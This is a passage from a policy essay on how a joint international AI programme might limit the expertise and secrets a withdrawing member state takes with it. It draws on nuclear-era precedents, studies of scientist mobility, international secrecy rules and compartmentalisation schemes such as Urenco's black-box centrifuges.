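The next month Charles de Gaulle's government founded an atomic energy commission, the CEA. The French scientists returned gradually after the liberation of 1944, according to the Nuclear Museum. Theatrum Belli's *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys* describes those who came back from Canada as the commission's founding core. Guéron ran the CEA's chemistry and later became the first director of its research centre at Saclay, according to the Nuclear Museum. Kowarski's first French reactor, which used heavy water as ZEEP had, started up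 in December 1948. Goldschmidt's chemists isolated France's first plutonium in 1949.

France had a working reactor about three years after founding the CEA, with only a handful of scientists trained at joint laboratories. Britain had about two dozen who had returned from Los Alamos. France did not test a bomb until February 1960, for political as well as technical reasons.

After Montreal, Halban took a post at Oxford and returned to France only in the 1950s. Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian physicist, moved from Montreal to a British laboratory and in 1950 secretly left for the Soviet Union, where he spent the rest of his career at Dubna. The states that had employed him in Montreal had no way to get him back.

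### What scientists produce after they move

These stories concern exceptional people, and historians remember them because their projects succeeded. Two groups of economic studies give a better idea of what usually happens.

Foreigners earn a large share of American doctorates in science and engineering, and most are still in the United States ten years later, as Kahn and MacGarvie note in *Do Return Requirements Increase International Knowledge Diffusion?* (2013). Comparing those who stay with those who leave would be misleading, because the best researchers may get the job offers that let them stay. A visa rule allows a fairer comparison. Foreign students on Fulbright fellowships, which the US government funds, must leave when they finish, while many similar students may stay.

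*The Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation in Science*, by Kahn and MacGarvie, compares 244 Fulbright scientists, who were required to leave the United States after their studies, with 244 similar scientists who were not. After graduation, the Fulbright group spent more than twice as many years outside the United States. They also wrote more papers with colleagues in their home countries and fewer with Americans.

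The effect on their research depended on where they lived. *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2016) used the visa rule to separate the effect of location from differences in ability. Scientists in countries with low income per head produced much less research than they would have in the United States, but the study found no such loss in rich countries. A wealthy state that left an AI programme could therefore expect its returning scientists to remain as productive as they would have been abroad, while a poor one might be unable to give them the resources they need. The study covered many scientific fields, so it may understate the difference in AI, where frontier work needs a large computing cluster.

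The remaining members also lose something when scientists go home. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared two shocks to German science. The Nazi government dismissed scientists, most of them Jewish, from some university departments and hardly any from others. Allied bombing later destroyed the buildings of some departments but not others. Where the bombs fell was largely unrelated to the dismissals, so Waldinger could estimate the two effects separately.

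| Loss to a department | Immediate fall in output | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent of its scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | Yes |
| 10 per cent of its buildings and equipment | 0.05 standard deviations | No |

Measured in standard deviations, the usual spread in output, losing scientists did about four times as much damage as losing the same share of facilities. Losing the most eminent scientists was especially harmful. On this evidence, a programme that lost a tenth of its researchers when a member left might be set back for longer than one that lost a tenth of its machines.

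The comparison probably overstates the importance of people in AI. Waldinger warned that modern research relies much more on expensive equipment than research at German universities did in the 1930s. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) add in *The returns to physical capital* that economists' advice on raising research productivity has concentrated on people and access to knowledge. A programme with plenty of applicants could also replace ordinary researchers faster than a German university could replace a famous professor under the Nazis.

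### Where AI researchers go

The best current evidence on whether AI researchers stay abroad comes from Chinese researchers in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, started with 675 researchers who had written 175 randomly chosen papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had earned their first degrees in China and were studying or working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

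This retention rate is high for a period of worsening relations, visa delays and criminal cases against Chinese scientists. However, the study classified institutions by where they were headquartered, so a researcher in an American company's Beijing office would count as staying in the United States.

The ten who left for China were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 started Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Retention rates can therefore be misleading, because a programme could keep nine out of ten of a departing state's scientists and still lose the one who founds a competing laboratory.

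Johnston and Zegart's 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, which traced the careers of 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers, seems at first to contradict this. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent had ended up in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them had also returned to China. Researchers who stayed longer in the United States were not noticeably more likely to remain there.

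Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and looked at where they went. Johnston and Zegart started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company, most of whom would already be in China, so that study's figures cannot show how likely a Chinese researcher in America is to go home. The finding about length of stay is also based on only 13 people.

The DeepSeek study is more useful for showing how much a national laboratory depends on foreign training. Of the 271 authors whose careers Johnston and Zegart could trace, 145, or 53.5 per cent, had worked and studied only in China. Eighty had some American affiliation, and they were the most cited group. An earlier Stanford HAI brief had found 49 researchers with American affiliations credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Foreign experience helped, but a country with strong universities could staff most of a frontier laboratory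 without it. Scientists returning to such a country from a joint programme add less than the French physicists did.

### When a state keeps its scientists at home

A government can also stop its scientists from travelling. In 2025 Chinese authorities advised leading AI researchers to avoid the United States. By May 2026 they required some staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad, according to Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and managers of state companies.

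In September the Chinese authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to a later Bloomberg report cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) adds that this was not a complete ban and that it was unclear whether it applied to the families of all restricted employees. The accounts come from anonymous sources, so the number of people affected is unknown.

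A Chinese regulation on exit and entry took effect on 15 September. Article 4 lets national authorities bar citizens from leaving the country for breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security, according to Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). The article sets no time limit on the ban. Officials must normally give written reasons, but they may withhold them when national security is involved. They can also refuse exit to someone who makes false statements, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026). This could apply to a scientist who described a move to a foreign laboratory as a holiday.

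Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, interpret the regulation as not allowing the authorities to ban people from leaving solely because of their job or employer. They still advise companies to review the position of technical staff who plan to join a foreign competitor or take part in joint research after leaving. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, was more sceptical. He told AFP that officials could define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

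Another government could use powers like China's against a joint programme of this kind, though China has not joined one. A member that planned to leave could wait for its scientists to come home on holiday and then refuse to let them return. The programme would lose researchers in the middle of their projects, and the state would keep their skills whether or not they wanted to work for it.

Bloomberg suggests that travel limits may also backfire by leading ambitious engineers to move abroad earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent, as Nusca reports in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026).

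### Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen

A state can also recruit people who learned their skills in a project it never joined. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits of the most advanced chips. It has never sold one to a customer in China. Yet Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a team of former ASML engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025.

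To attract chip experts from abroad, China offered signing bonuses starting at about $420,000 to $700,000 and help buying a home. The recruits included recently retired Chinese-born engineers, who had valuable knowledge and fewer professional ties to protect. One engineer received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the compound, he recognised former colleagues who were also working under aliases.

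ASML told Reuters that it "cannot control or restrict where former employees work", although confidentiality clauses still bind them. European privacy law also limits how far the company can track them. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it had accused of stealing trade secrets, but he declared bankruptcy and carried on working in Beijing.

Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that the machine would have been nearly impossible to build without the ASML veterans. The claim is plausible, but the sources' anonymity makes it hard to check. The recruits also had help from parts of older ASML machines, which China was buying second-hand, and from about 100 young graduates who were taking components apart and reassembling them under cameras.

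By December 2025 the prototype was producing ultraviolet light but had made no working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. The main obstacle was the optics, which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss. Engineers from ASML could not supply the skills of Zeiss's staff. A state that recruited a joint programme's former staff might similarly get the people who trained the models but not those who knew how to build the cluster.

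### Quotas, bars and offers to stay

The simplest way to limit what one member's scientists take home is a quota, a ceiling on each nationality's share of the staff. It would also keep the programme from relying too heavily on a country that might leave. But a quota could force the programme to reject its best applicants, and it would penalise countries that supply more talent than money. Five scientists were enough to matter in Montreal, so a ceiling low enough to make a departure harmless might leave a member with hardly any staff.

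Barring the nationals of doubtful members would go further, but it could make recruitment much harder. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a Paulson Institute study which found that 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. An American programme that excluded them all would lose more than a third of its best candidates. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes how much American technology companies still rely on Chinese researchers.

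It would also be unfair to judge people by their government's reliability. A member that paid its share would hardly accept a rule that kept its citizens out of the laboratory, and might leave because of it. Suspicion can also cause the loss of expertise it is meant to prevent, as it did in the United States. In 1950 officials withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, on suspicion of communist ties, and then kept him in the country for five years. He went to China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

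Screening individuals is fairer, but it can still exclude people who have done nothing wrong. The Dutch government is developing rules that would require research institutions to screen people for access to sensitive technology. Reuters quotes the defence ministry as wanting to exclude people with "ill intentions" and those "at risk of being pressured". The second group might include anyone with parents in an authoritarian country. A programme could reduce this unfairness by screening every nationality, limiting checks to its most sensitive posts and allowing appeals.

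Retention offers let scientists from a departing state decide for themselves whether to stay. The programme could promise that they would keep their posts and pay, and add a bonus for staying. Paying each of 50 scientists the $700,000 that China offered some chip experts would cost $35 million, or 7 per cent of the $500 million that Abecassis and colleagues estimate for a leading training run in 2025. The money would be well spent if it kept a few people who could otherwise start a rival programme, but the offer would have to compete with private AI companies as well as the home government.

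The departing state could reasonably object to losing these scientists, because it might have paid for their education and sent them abroad expecting them to return. A smaller or poorer country would feel the loss most, and might refuse to send its best people if it expected the programme to keep them. The members could agree in advance that the programme would repay part of the training costs for each scientist who stayed, although this would not replace the lost expertise.

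An offer doesn't help a scientist who has no right to remain in the country. Residence often depends on a job or a sponsoring institution, so a scientist could have to leave when a secondment ends. According to the Institute for Progress (2024), many postdoctoral researchers already have to leave the United States because most hold J-1 visas, which typically require them to return home. In a joint programme, such a rule would send scientists back to the departing state even if its partners wanted to keep them.

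The programme cannot grant residence, but the founding treaty could oblige the host state to give staff and their families several years' residence after their home state leaves. The permit would need to include access to work, since a host government can shut out foreign staff who are still in the country. The American order of 2026 on Anthropic's models, for example, covered the company's own foreign employees.

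The treaty would also need to let families join scientists at the start of their posts. If a scientist's children were still in their home country when relations broke down, its government could refuse to let them leave, and the offer of a permit would be of little use.

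## Secrecy duties of international staff after they leave

A scientist who goes home from a joint laboratory may still have a duty to keep its secrets. International organisations have long imposed such duties, because their officials see confidential material from many governments and often go on to work for one of them. A joint AI programme could copy these rules. They bind the individual, so they can still apply after the scientist's home state leaves the programme.

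### What former officials must keep secret

The United Nations (2016) forbids its staff to give any government, organisation or person non-public information they know through their position, unless doing so is part of their normal work or the Secretary-General has authorised it. The current edition of the staff regulations (United Nations, 2024) lists no substantive change to this rule.

The IAEA's staff regulations, *Statut du personnel de l'Agence* (2002), are stricter. They also bar officials from using unpublished information to their own advantage, and they require the director general's written approval to publish anything based on it. According to a letter from Iran that the agency circulated, *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), departing staff must also affirm that they have kept no confidential documents about nuclear inspections.

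The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants to check that states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* gives OPCW staff two overlapping duties. They must not disclose confidential information to unauthorised people, even after they leave. They must also sign individual secrecy agreements, which expire five years after their employment ends and for which the OPCW (2015) has a standard text. Once his agreement expires, a former inspector could argue that the treaty binds only states and that only the agreement bound him personally. The organisation could answer that he accepted the treaty's terms when he took the job, but an agreement with no end date would avoid the dispute.

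European law has separate rules for business and nuclear secrets. Article 339 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* protects information covered by professional secrecy, especially information about companies, their business relations and their costs. Article 194 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) covers any facts, knowledge, documents or objects that a member state or a Euratom institution has classified. An AI programme would need a rule closer to Euratom's, which also binds contractors and other outsiders who learn secrets through their dealings with a joint installation.

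| Rule | Who is bound | For how long | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations staff regulations | Staff | No end date | For former staff, a note on file that can prevent re-employment |
| IAEA staff regulations | Staff, whether hired directly or seconded | No end date | None in the rule itself |
| OPCW confidentiality annex | The director-general, inspectors and other staff | No end date under the annex, five years under the signed agreement | Disciplinary measures, and loss of immunity in serious cases |
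| Article 339, European Union | Members of institutions and committees, officials and other servants | No end date | None in the article itself |
| Article 194, Euratom | The same groups, and outsiders who learn classified information through their dealings with Euratom | No end date | Prosecution in a member state |

### How an organisation can punish a leak

An employer normally starts with discipline. The United Nations' *Disciplinary measures* lists nine penalties, from a written censure to dismissal. Most affect a person's post, pay or promotion, so they have little effect on somebody who has already left. The organisation can also make staff repay a financial loss they caused deliberately or through gross negligence, but the rule is worded for current staff. If a former official ignores the secrecy duty, the only consequence the UN's commentary mentions is the note on file.

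Another way to enforce secrecy is to take away benefits. The UN's exhaustive list of penalties doesn't include cutting a pension, but European Union staff rules allow an institution to withhold part of a retired official's pension for a fixed period. A joint AI programme could do something similar by paying part of each engineer's salary in instalments over the years after they leave, on condition that they keep the programme's secrets. However, a home government that wanted the secrets could offer the engineer more than the remaining instalments.

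Administrative tribunals, the special courts for staff of international organisations, mostly protect the employee. The UN must notify staff of the allegations and let them respond before it imposes a penalty, which they can then challenge before the UN Dispute Tribunal. The UN cannot use that tribunal to sue a former official for leaking. A programme that withheld deferred pay would probably have to defend its decision before a similar tribunal, so it would need evidence of the leak that it was willing to show.

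International officials usually cannot be tried in national courts for their official acts unless the organisation waives their immunity. At the UN, only the Secretary-General can decide this, while the IAEA's director general consults the agency's board where appropriate. Passing secrets to a government after leaving the job is hardly an official act, so the suspect may have no immunity to waive. The prosecutor may still need a waiver for current officials to testify that the information was secret. The programme would then have to decide how much of that information to reveal in court to support the prosecution.

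The leak must also be a crime under the law the court applies. Many states' secrecy laws are written mainly to protect their own secrets, and might not cover a training method that belonged to an international laboratory. For Euratom, Article 194 requires every member state to treat a breach as an offence under its own secrecy laws, and to prosecute anyone within its jurisdiction if the European Commission or another member state concerned asks it to. The OPCW's members have promised only to support investigations of leaks "to the extent possible".

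A government whose secrets have leaked depends on the organisation to act. In its 2021 letter, Iran asked the IAEA to investigate its repeated complaints against Olli Heinonen, who had run the agency's inspections department until 2010. The letter gives no example of what Heinonen had disclosed, and Iran had its own reasons for wanting discreet inspectors. Iran also proposed a permanent commission to settle confidentiality disputes, modelled on what the OPCW's *Recommendations for Procedures to Be Followed in Case of Breaches* (2019) calls the Confidentiality Commission. The OPCW commission considers breaches that involve both the organisation and a member state, so a state that had left the convention might not have to take part.

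### When the official's home state has left

Suppose an engineer returns to a state that has left a joint AI programme and gives its defence ministry a confidential training log. A ban on working for the programme again would not affect the engineer, because the programme no longer hires that state's citizens. The ministry can replace any lost pension. The state's prosecutors have no reason to charge someone who has helped the state, and its laws may not make the disclosure a crime. The remaining members could ask for extradition, but many states never extradite their own citizens.

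The home state may also require its citizens to support its intelligence work, as China's 2017 intelligence law does. An engineer asked for secrets under such a law would have to choose between keeping them for a former employer abroad and obeying the government at home.

Britain's departure from Euratom in 2020 is a milder case of a member leaving a nuclear secrecy system. The *European Communities Act 1972* had made it a crime under British law to disclose Euratom's classified information, even abroad and even after a person had stopped working with Euratom. Britain repealed the whole act when it left, so a prosecutor would now probably have to rely on another law.

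The Brexit withdrawal agreement kept the European rules on classified information in force for what Britain had already received. It also required Britain to ensure that people on its territory continued to respect professional secrecy. Both sides wanted to keep cooperating and spent years negotiating the terms. A state that leaves an AI programme in anger is unlikely to sign anything comparable afterwards, so the founding treaty would need to list the duty to prosecute breaches of secrecy among those that continue after exit, though a former member could still ignore it.

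The remaining members would have more success enforcing secrecy on former staff who travel. If they all made it a crime to disclose the programme's secrets anywhere in the world, a former engineer who did so could be arrested at a conference in any of their countries. That risk would matter much more to a scientist who wanted an international career than to one who was content to stay at home.

### Florence Hartmann and the Yugoslavia tribunal

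Florence Hartmann's case shows how hard it is to enforce a conviction even against someone from a friendly state. Hartmann, a French journalist, was spokeswoman for the chief prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia from 2000 to 2006. In a 2007 book and a 2008 article, she described two confidential decisions by the tribunal's appeal judges, which had allowed Serbia to keep parts of its wartime defence records secret.

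In September 2009 the tribunal convicted Hartmann of contempt of court and fined her €7,000. She had argued that much of what she wrote was already public. She also thought people had a right to know about the decisions, because she believed the decisions had kept evidence of Serbia's role in the Srebrenica massacre from the International Court of Justice. The judges found that she had revealed more than was already known, and that such disclosures could discourage states from giving the tribunal evidence.

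Hartmann lost her appeal in July 2011. That November the judges ruled that she had not paid the fine, replaced it with seven days in prison and asked France to arrest her. France refused because its law on cooperation with the tribunal covered war crimes and the other grave offences the tribunal had been created to try, but not contempt. Hartmann stayed free until March 2016, when she went to The Hague to hear the verdict on Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader of the Bosnian Serbs. Guards arrested her outside the court, and the tribunal released her after five days.

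France was a member of the UN and had no use for the information, but it still did not hand Hartmann over. A state that had left a joint programme and wanted its secrets would have a much stronger motive to refuse. The tribunal was also a criminal court and could convict Hartmann itself, which an AI programme probably could not do. It charged her with disobeying court orders and did not have to rely on the secrecy rule in her UN contract. A research laboratory would have to persuade some country's prosecutors to act.

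### The OPCW inspectors and Douma

On 7 April 2018 an attack killed about 40 people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. In March 2019 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. Two months later an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, appeared online. He thought two gas cylinders at the scene had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. This mattered because only the Syrian government and its allies had aircraft in the area.

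The OPCW ordered an inquiry, which reported in February 2020 that Henderson and a second inspector had broken their duty to protect confidential information. Neither still worked for the OPCW, so it could not dismiss them. Its director-general, Fernando Arias, said the two were not whistle-blowers and could not accept that the evidence did not support their views.

Both inspectors believed that the OPCW had shut out legitimate scientific objections. The second inspector had complained to managers in June 2018 that an edited draft of the interim report misrepresented the facts. In January 2020 Henderson told an informal meeting of UN Security Council members, which Russia had called, that the final report contradicted the views of the team that had gone to Douma. The OPCW replied that Henderson had not belonged to the fact-finding mission, which he disputed, and that most of the analysis took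 place after both men's involvement had ended.

Whether they broke their secrecy duty doesn't depend on whether they were right about Douma. In January 2023 another OPCW team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. That conclusion counts against Henderson's assessment, but it doesn't show whether managers handled the objections fairly in 2018.

A joint AI programme could face a similar dispute if a former engineer believed it had ignored evidence that a model was dangerous. Under most of the rules above, publishing a confidential safety test would be as much a breach as selling it to a hostile ministry. The programme could let current and former staff take such objections to an independent panel cleared to see the evidence. Engineers would then have less reason to go to the press, and a rival government would find it harder to present a leak as an act of conscience.

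### Where confidential information ends and skill begins

A secrecy duty can cover a fact that someone else could write down, such as the settings of a particular training run, but not, sensibly, an engineer's general ability to train models. Courts have had to distinguish between the two when ordinary employees move to a competitor.

In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler*, a leading English case of 1986, a sales manager had left a company that sold chickens from refrigerated vans and had set up a rival business with several colleagues. The company wanted to stop him from using what he knew about its customers, delivery routes and prices. The Court of Appeal ruled against the company, holding that a former employee must keep an employer's trade secrets but may use other information that has become part of his own skill and knowledge. To tell the two apart, the court considered the kind of job, the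 kind of information, whether the employer had stressed that the information was secret, and how easily it could be separated from what the employee was free to use.

The European Union's 2016 directive on trade secrets also protects workers' freedom to use experience and skills they have honestly acquired. These laws concern private employers, and the members of a joint programme could agree on stricter rules. However, a scientist could obey a ban on using general skills only by leaving the profession, and few good researchers would join on those terms.

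The hardest cases involve knowledge of past failures. Suppose the joint laboratory lost five weeks of a large training run because it had stored certain values with too little precision, and the rounding errors grew until the model stopped learning. An engineer who watched this happen goes home after her state leaves, and her new team proposes the same setting for a national model.

| What she does | What she draws on | Do the rules forbid it? |
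|---|---|---|
| Shows the team the joint laboratory's error curves | Confidential information | Yes, if they are unpublished |
| Tells the team that the joint laboratory tried this and failed | Confidential information | Yes, if the failure is unpublished |
| Chooses a finer setting and gives no reason | Confidential information and skill | Probably not under the UN rule, which covers only communication |
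| Suggests a cheap test for rounding errors before the run | Mostly skill | No |

The IAEA's ban on using information applies only to private advantage, so it does not clearly cover the engineer's silent choice of a finer setting, which benefits her government more than it benefits her. A joint programme could forbid any use of confidential information outside its own work. American trade secret law offers some support for this, since the official commentary on the model state law accepts that proof that a process will not work can be a trade secret. If the five weeks cost a tenth of a $500 million training run, a choice based on such proof saves her government $50 million.

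The remaining members would still have no evidence of a breach, because they would see only a national model that had trained normally. Her team might have learned to avoid the mistake from a paper, a small test or an AI agent. Even she might not be sure whether she was remembering the failed run or relying on judgement built up over years.

The programme could reduce the number of doubtful cases by giving departing staff a short written list of the results they must not disclose or use. This would meet two of the English court's tests, because the programme would have stressed that these results were secret and separated them from everything else. Each item could have its own end date. A training setting might need protection for a year or two, while a test that drew out a model's knowledge of biological weapons might need it for decades. The OPCW's annex already requires its classification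 system to include criteria for how long information stays confidential.

### Career officials and seconded staff

Unlike career officials, who have no government post to return to, *seconded* officials are lent by a government for a limited period. The United Nations' *secondment from government service* explains that the UN appoints and pays such officials and that its rules apply to them, but they keep their right to return to their government job, with its promotions and pension. They therefore owe the same secrecy as their colleagues but face much stronger pressure to break it. They may not take instructions from their government while they serve, but when they return, that government decides their next post, and a superior may ask them what they saw.

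A seconded official who falls out with the home government can lose the international job as well. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet programme officer on secondment to the UN in New York, applied for asylum in the United States in 1983 and asked the UN to keep him on. The UN let his contract expire, partly because the Soviet government had not agreed to an extension. The UN's administrative tribunal ruled against him, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice declined to overturn that ruling. A scientist in a similar position at a joint AI laboratory might decide that cooperating with the home government was safer.

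Career staff are more independent, but their jobs are often less permanent than the name suggests. The IAEA's fixed-term contracts last at most five years and are renewable, with no right to renewal. An engineer near the end of one has to look for work, and the home government may make the best offer. Direct employment by the programme therefore makes it easier for staff to refuse a ministry's questions mainly while they hold the job, unless the programme also offers long contracts or help finding the next post.

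Secondment does have one advantage for the remaining members, because it rests on an agreement with the government as well as with the official. In that agreement, the government could promise not to question returning staff about classified work or punish them for staying silent, and a clause could keep both promises in force after the state leaves. The remaining members would then have a claim against the state itself, and a returning scientist would have a written reason to refuse to answer. However, the remaining members would rarely learn of a breach, because the questioning would take place in private and the scientist would have little reason to report it.

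## Dividing the research so that no member sees all of it

A joint AI programme could limit what a departing member keeps by dividing the work so that each participant sees only the part their task requires. This practice is called *compartmentalisation*. Unlike a secrecy duty, it does not depend on a former member's goodwill, because scientists can't pass on what they never learned. However, it slows the research from the first day, even if no member ever leaves.

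### Dividing by person, by state or by component

The simplest method is to divide the research by person, so that each employee learns only what their job requires. The Manhattan Project did this on a huge scale. Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum, and nobody could travel between sites without permission from General Leslie Groves, who ran the project.

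Dividing the research by person limits the damage one spy can do, but it protects less against a state whose staff can compare notes at home. If a programme assigns engineers at random to five compartments, a member with ten engineers has a 52 per cent chance of having somebody in every compartment, and a member with 20 has a 94 per cent chance.

Dividing the work by member state avoids this because each national team does only one part. A departing state would then know its own part thoroughly and little about the rest, like the British scientists who had never worked on plutonium production. However, the remaining members might lose the departing state's part. If one state alone prepared the training data, nobody else would know how to do it after that state left. The programme could assign two states to every part, but each state would then see more.

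Dividing by component hides the inside of a machine or program from the people who use it. An engineer can run a sealed server without knowing how it works.

All these methods still require someone to assemble the parts into a working model. In a joint AI programme, this would probably be the host state or the state that brought most of the technology. If that state left, it would take knowledge of the whole programme with it. Compartmentalisation therefore protects the leading member much better than it protects the junior partners.

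### Where an AI programme could be cut

The work of training a model has roughly five parts. One is choosing the *hyperparameters*, the settings that engineers fix for a training run, such as how fast the weights change. A team could do some of the work on each part separately, but faults often involve more than one part.

| Part | What a separate team could do | A fault that crosses the line |
|---|---|---|
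| Data | Collect and filter text | A batch of text upsets training only when the model is in a particular state |
| Training code | Write the code and test it on public data | A programming error looks like bad data |
| Hyperparameters | Very little without the code and data | Settings that suit one mixture of text fail on another |
| Evaluation | Question the model and score its answers | A high score may mean that the test questions were in the training data |
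| Hardware | Keep the chips and network running | A chip returns wrong numbers without reporting an error, and the code seems to be at fault |

Google's engineers ran into the first kind of fault while training PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights described in 2022. On about 20 occasions during the run, the model's errors jumped. Each time, they went back to a version saved about 100 steps before the jump and skipped a few hundred batches of text. When they tried suspect batches on a different saved version, the errors did not jump. The cause was a particular combination of text and weights, so a team that could see only the text would have found nothing wrong with it.

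Separating data, code and hyperparameters would therefore hamper the work most. The hyperparameters would also be hard to hide from the people who run the code, and are short enough to memorise.

Hardware is easier to separate, since cloud companies already run customers' training jobs without reading their code. Evaluation is easier still, because testers can do most of their work by querying the model. But to check whether test questions had leaked into the training data, they would have to search the data themselves or show the questions to the data team.

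When a run failed, the programme could open its compartments to a small mixed team and record what each person saw. Permission would have to come quickly, because if a $500 million run takes 100 days, leaving the cluster idle for three days would waste about $15 million. An AI agent with access to all five parts might find the fault sooner and give each team only its own instructions, although a team could still learn something about the data from an instruction such as "skip these batches".

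### Groves and the colloquium at Los Alamos

Scientists on the Manhattan Project argued with Groves about the same problem in 1943. He had arranged the work so that researchers at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley knew only about their own part, and he wanted the same policy inside the new weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, as Seidel recounts in *Here's your damned organization chart*. Edward Condon, the deputy director, resigned on 26 April, telling the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, that the policy meant working "with three hands tied behind your back". Condon thought the rules would cut the laboratory off from the sites it depended on.

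The next month the physicist Hans Bethe suggested a weekly technical meeting, the colloquium, where staff could discuss the laboratory's problems. Groves called it a major security hazard. Oppenheimer answered that scientists who understood the whole project would better understand why they had to keep it secret.

According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, they compromised by letting scientists attend but not technicians, and Groves still forbade discussion of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge, and of production schedules, although Los Alamos badly needed this information. Oppenheimer's rule for written material was that anyone could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or maintain security more easily.

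Groves had reasons for being strict. He saw the scientists' work as crucial, but as only one of many critical components (Goldberg, 1995, *Groves and the Scientists*). He also had spies at Los Alamos to contend with. Klaus Fuchs gave information to the Soviet Union, and Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, independently gave it data that helped confirm what Fuchs had supplied.

The colloquium was probably not the main reason for those leaks. Compartments can only keep a spy from learning about other people's work, and Fuchs worked on implosion himself, so he would have seen the most valuable part even under Groves's rules.

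The Los Alamos compromise, which let scientists talk freely inside a guarded fence, would also do little to limit what a state keeps after leaving. The fence protected the work from outsiders, but in a joint AI programme the departing state's scientists would have been working inside it.

### Black-box centrifuges

Compartmentalisation by component has worked between states in the nuclear industry. Urenco, which Britain, Germany and the Netherlands set up in 1971, developed some of the world's best centrifuges for enriching uranium. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan stole its technology for Pakistan. When the French company Areva wanted centrifuges for a new plant, the three governments agreed to supply the machines without giving Areva the design.

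*Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) describes how Urenco transferred its centrifuge know-how to the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which it owns equally with Areva. ETC designs and makes the machines, while its owners run the enrichment plants and compete for customers. In principle, every plant in Europe and the United States that uses ETC's technology, including Urenco's own, is a black box even to the company that runs it.

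These are large industrial plants. World Nuclear News' *Areva's American enrichment plan* gives the French plant's licensed capacity as 8.2 million separative work units, the industry's measure of enrichment. That is about half of Urenco's total capacity at the end of 2012. Urenco also opened a plant in New Mexico in 2010 under a separate treaty with the United States.

According to a trade-press report that the French campaign group Sortir du nucléaire reproduced, Urenco was not worried about losing its technical lead to Areva, because Areva would not see the design. Areva accepted this partly because it did not need the design to sell enriched uranium, which it could weigh and test.

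The governments also removed several reasons for prying. The UK government's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007) contains the treaty they signed with France at Cardiff in 2005. The treaty entitles Urenco and Areva to as many centrifuges as they certify they need, and forbids ETC to discriminate between customers or plants in the four countries. The governments promised not to support commercial centrifuge research elsewhere unless they had first offered it to ETC. Owning shares in ETC gives nobody access to classified information, but authorised citizens of all four countries may see it if their jobs require it.

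A government can withdraw from the Cardiff treaty in 2036 at the earliest, with at least a year's notice. The parties must then agree on how to continue the safeguards, the ban on weapons use and the protection of classified information. Until they do, the existing rules on all three stay in force. The right to new centrifuges does not continue, so if France left, Areva's successor could keep running its installed machines but would have no treaty right to replacements.

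As customers, France and the United States had little reason to break the machines open, because both already had nuclear weapons and their own experience of enrichment. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017) judges the black-box approach viable for a German proposal to put enrichment under multilateral control, but places that proposal among the more unrealistic ones. No hostile government has yet tested the approach by seizing a plant.

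In AI, the equivalent of ETC would be a jointly owned company that kept the data recipe, training code and hyperparameters to itself. A member's hospitals could send it medical records in their own language and get back a model adapted to those records, without learning how the company had trained it. Members would need a guaranteed share of the company's work, or they would have good reason to start programmes of their own.

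This arrangement would work better for states that want to use AI than for states that want to learn how to build it. Areva's operators did not need to improve the centrifuge, but many governments would join an AI programme so that their scientists could improve its methods. A model's answers also reveal more about the model than enriched uranium does about a centrifuge, because another developer can train its own model on them.

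### What wartime secrecy orders cost

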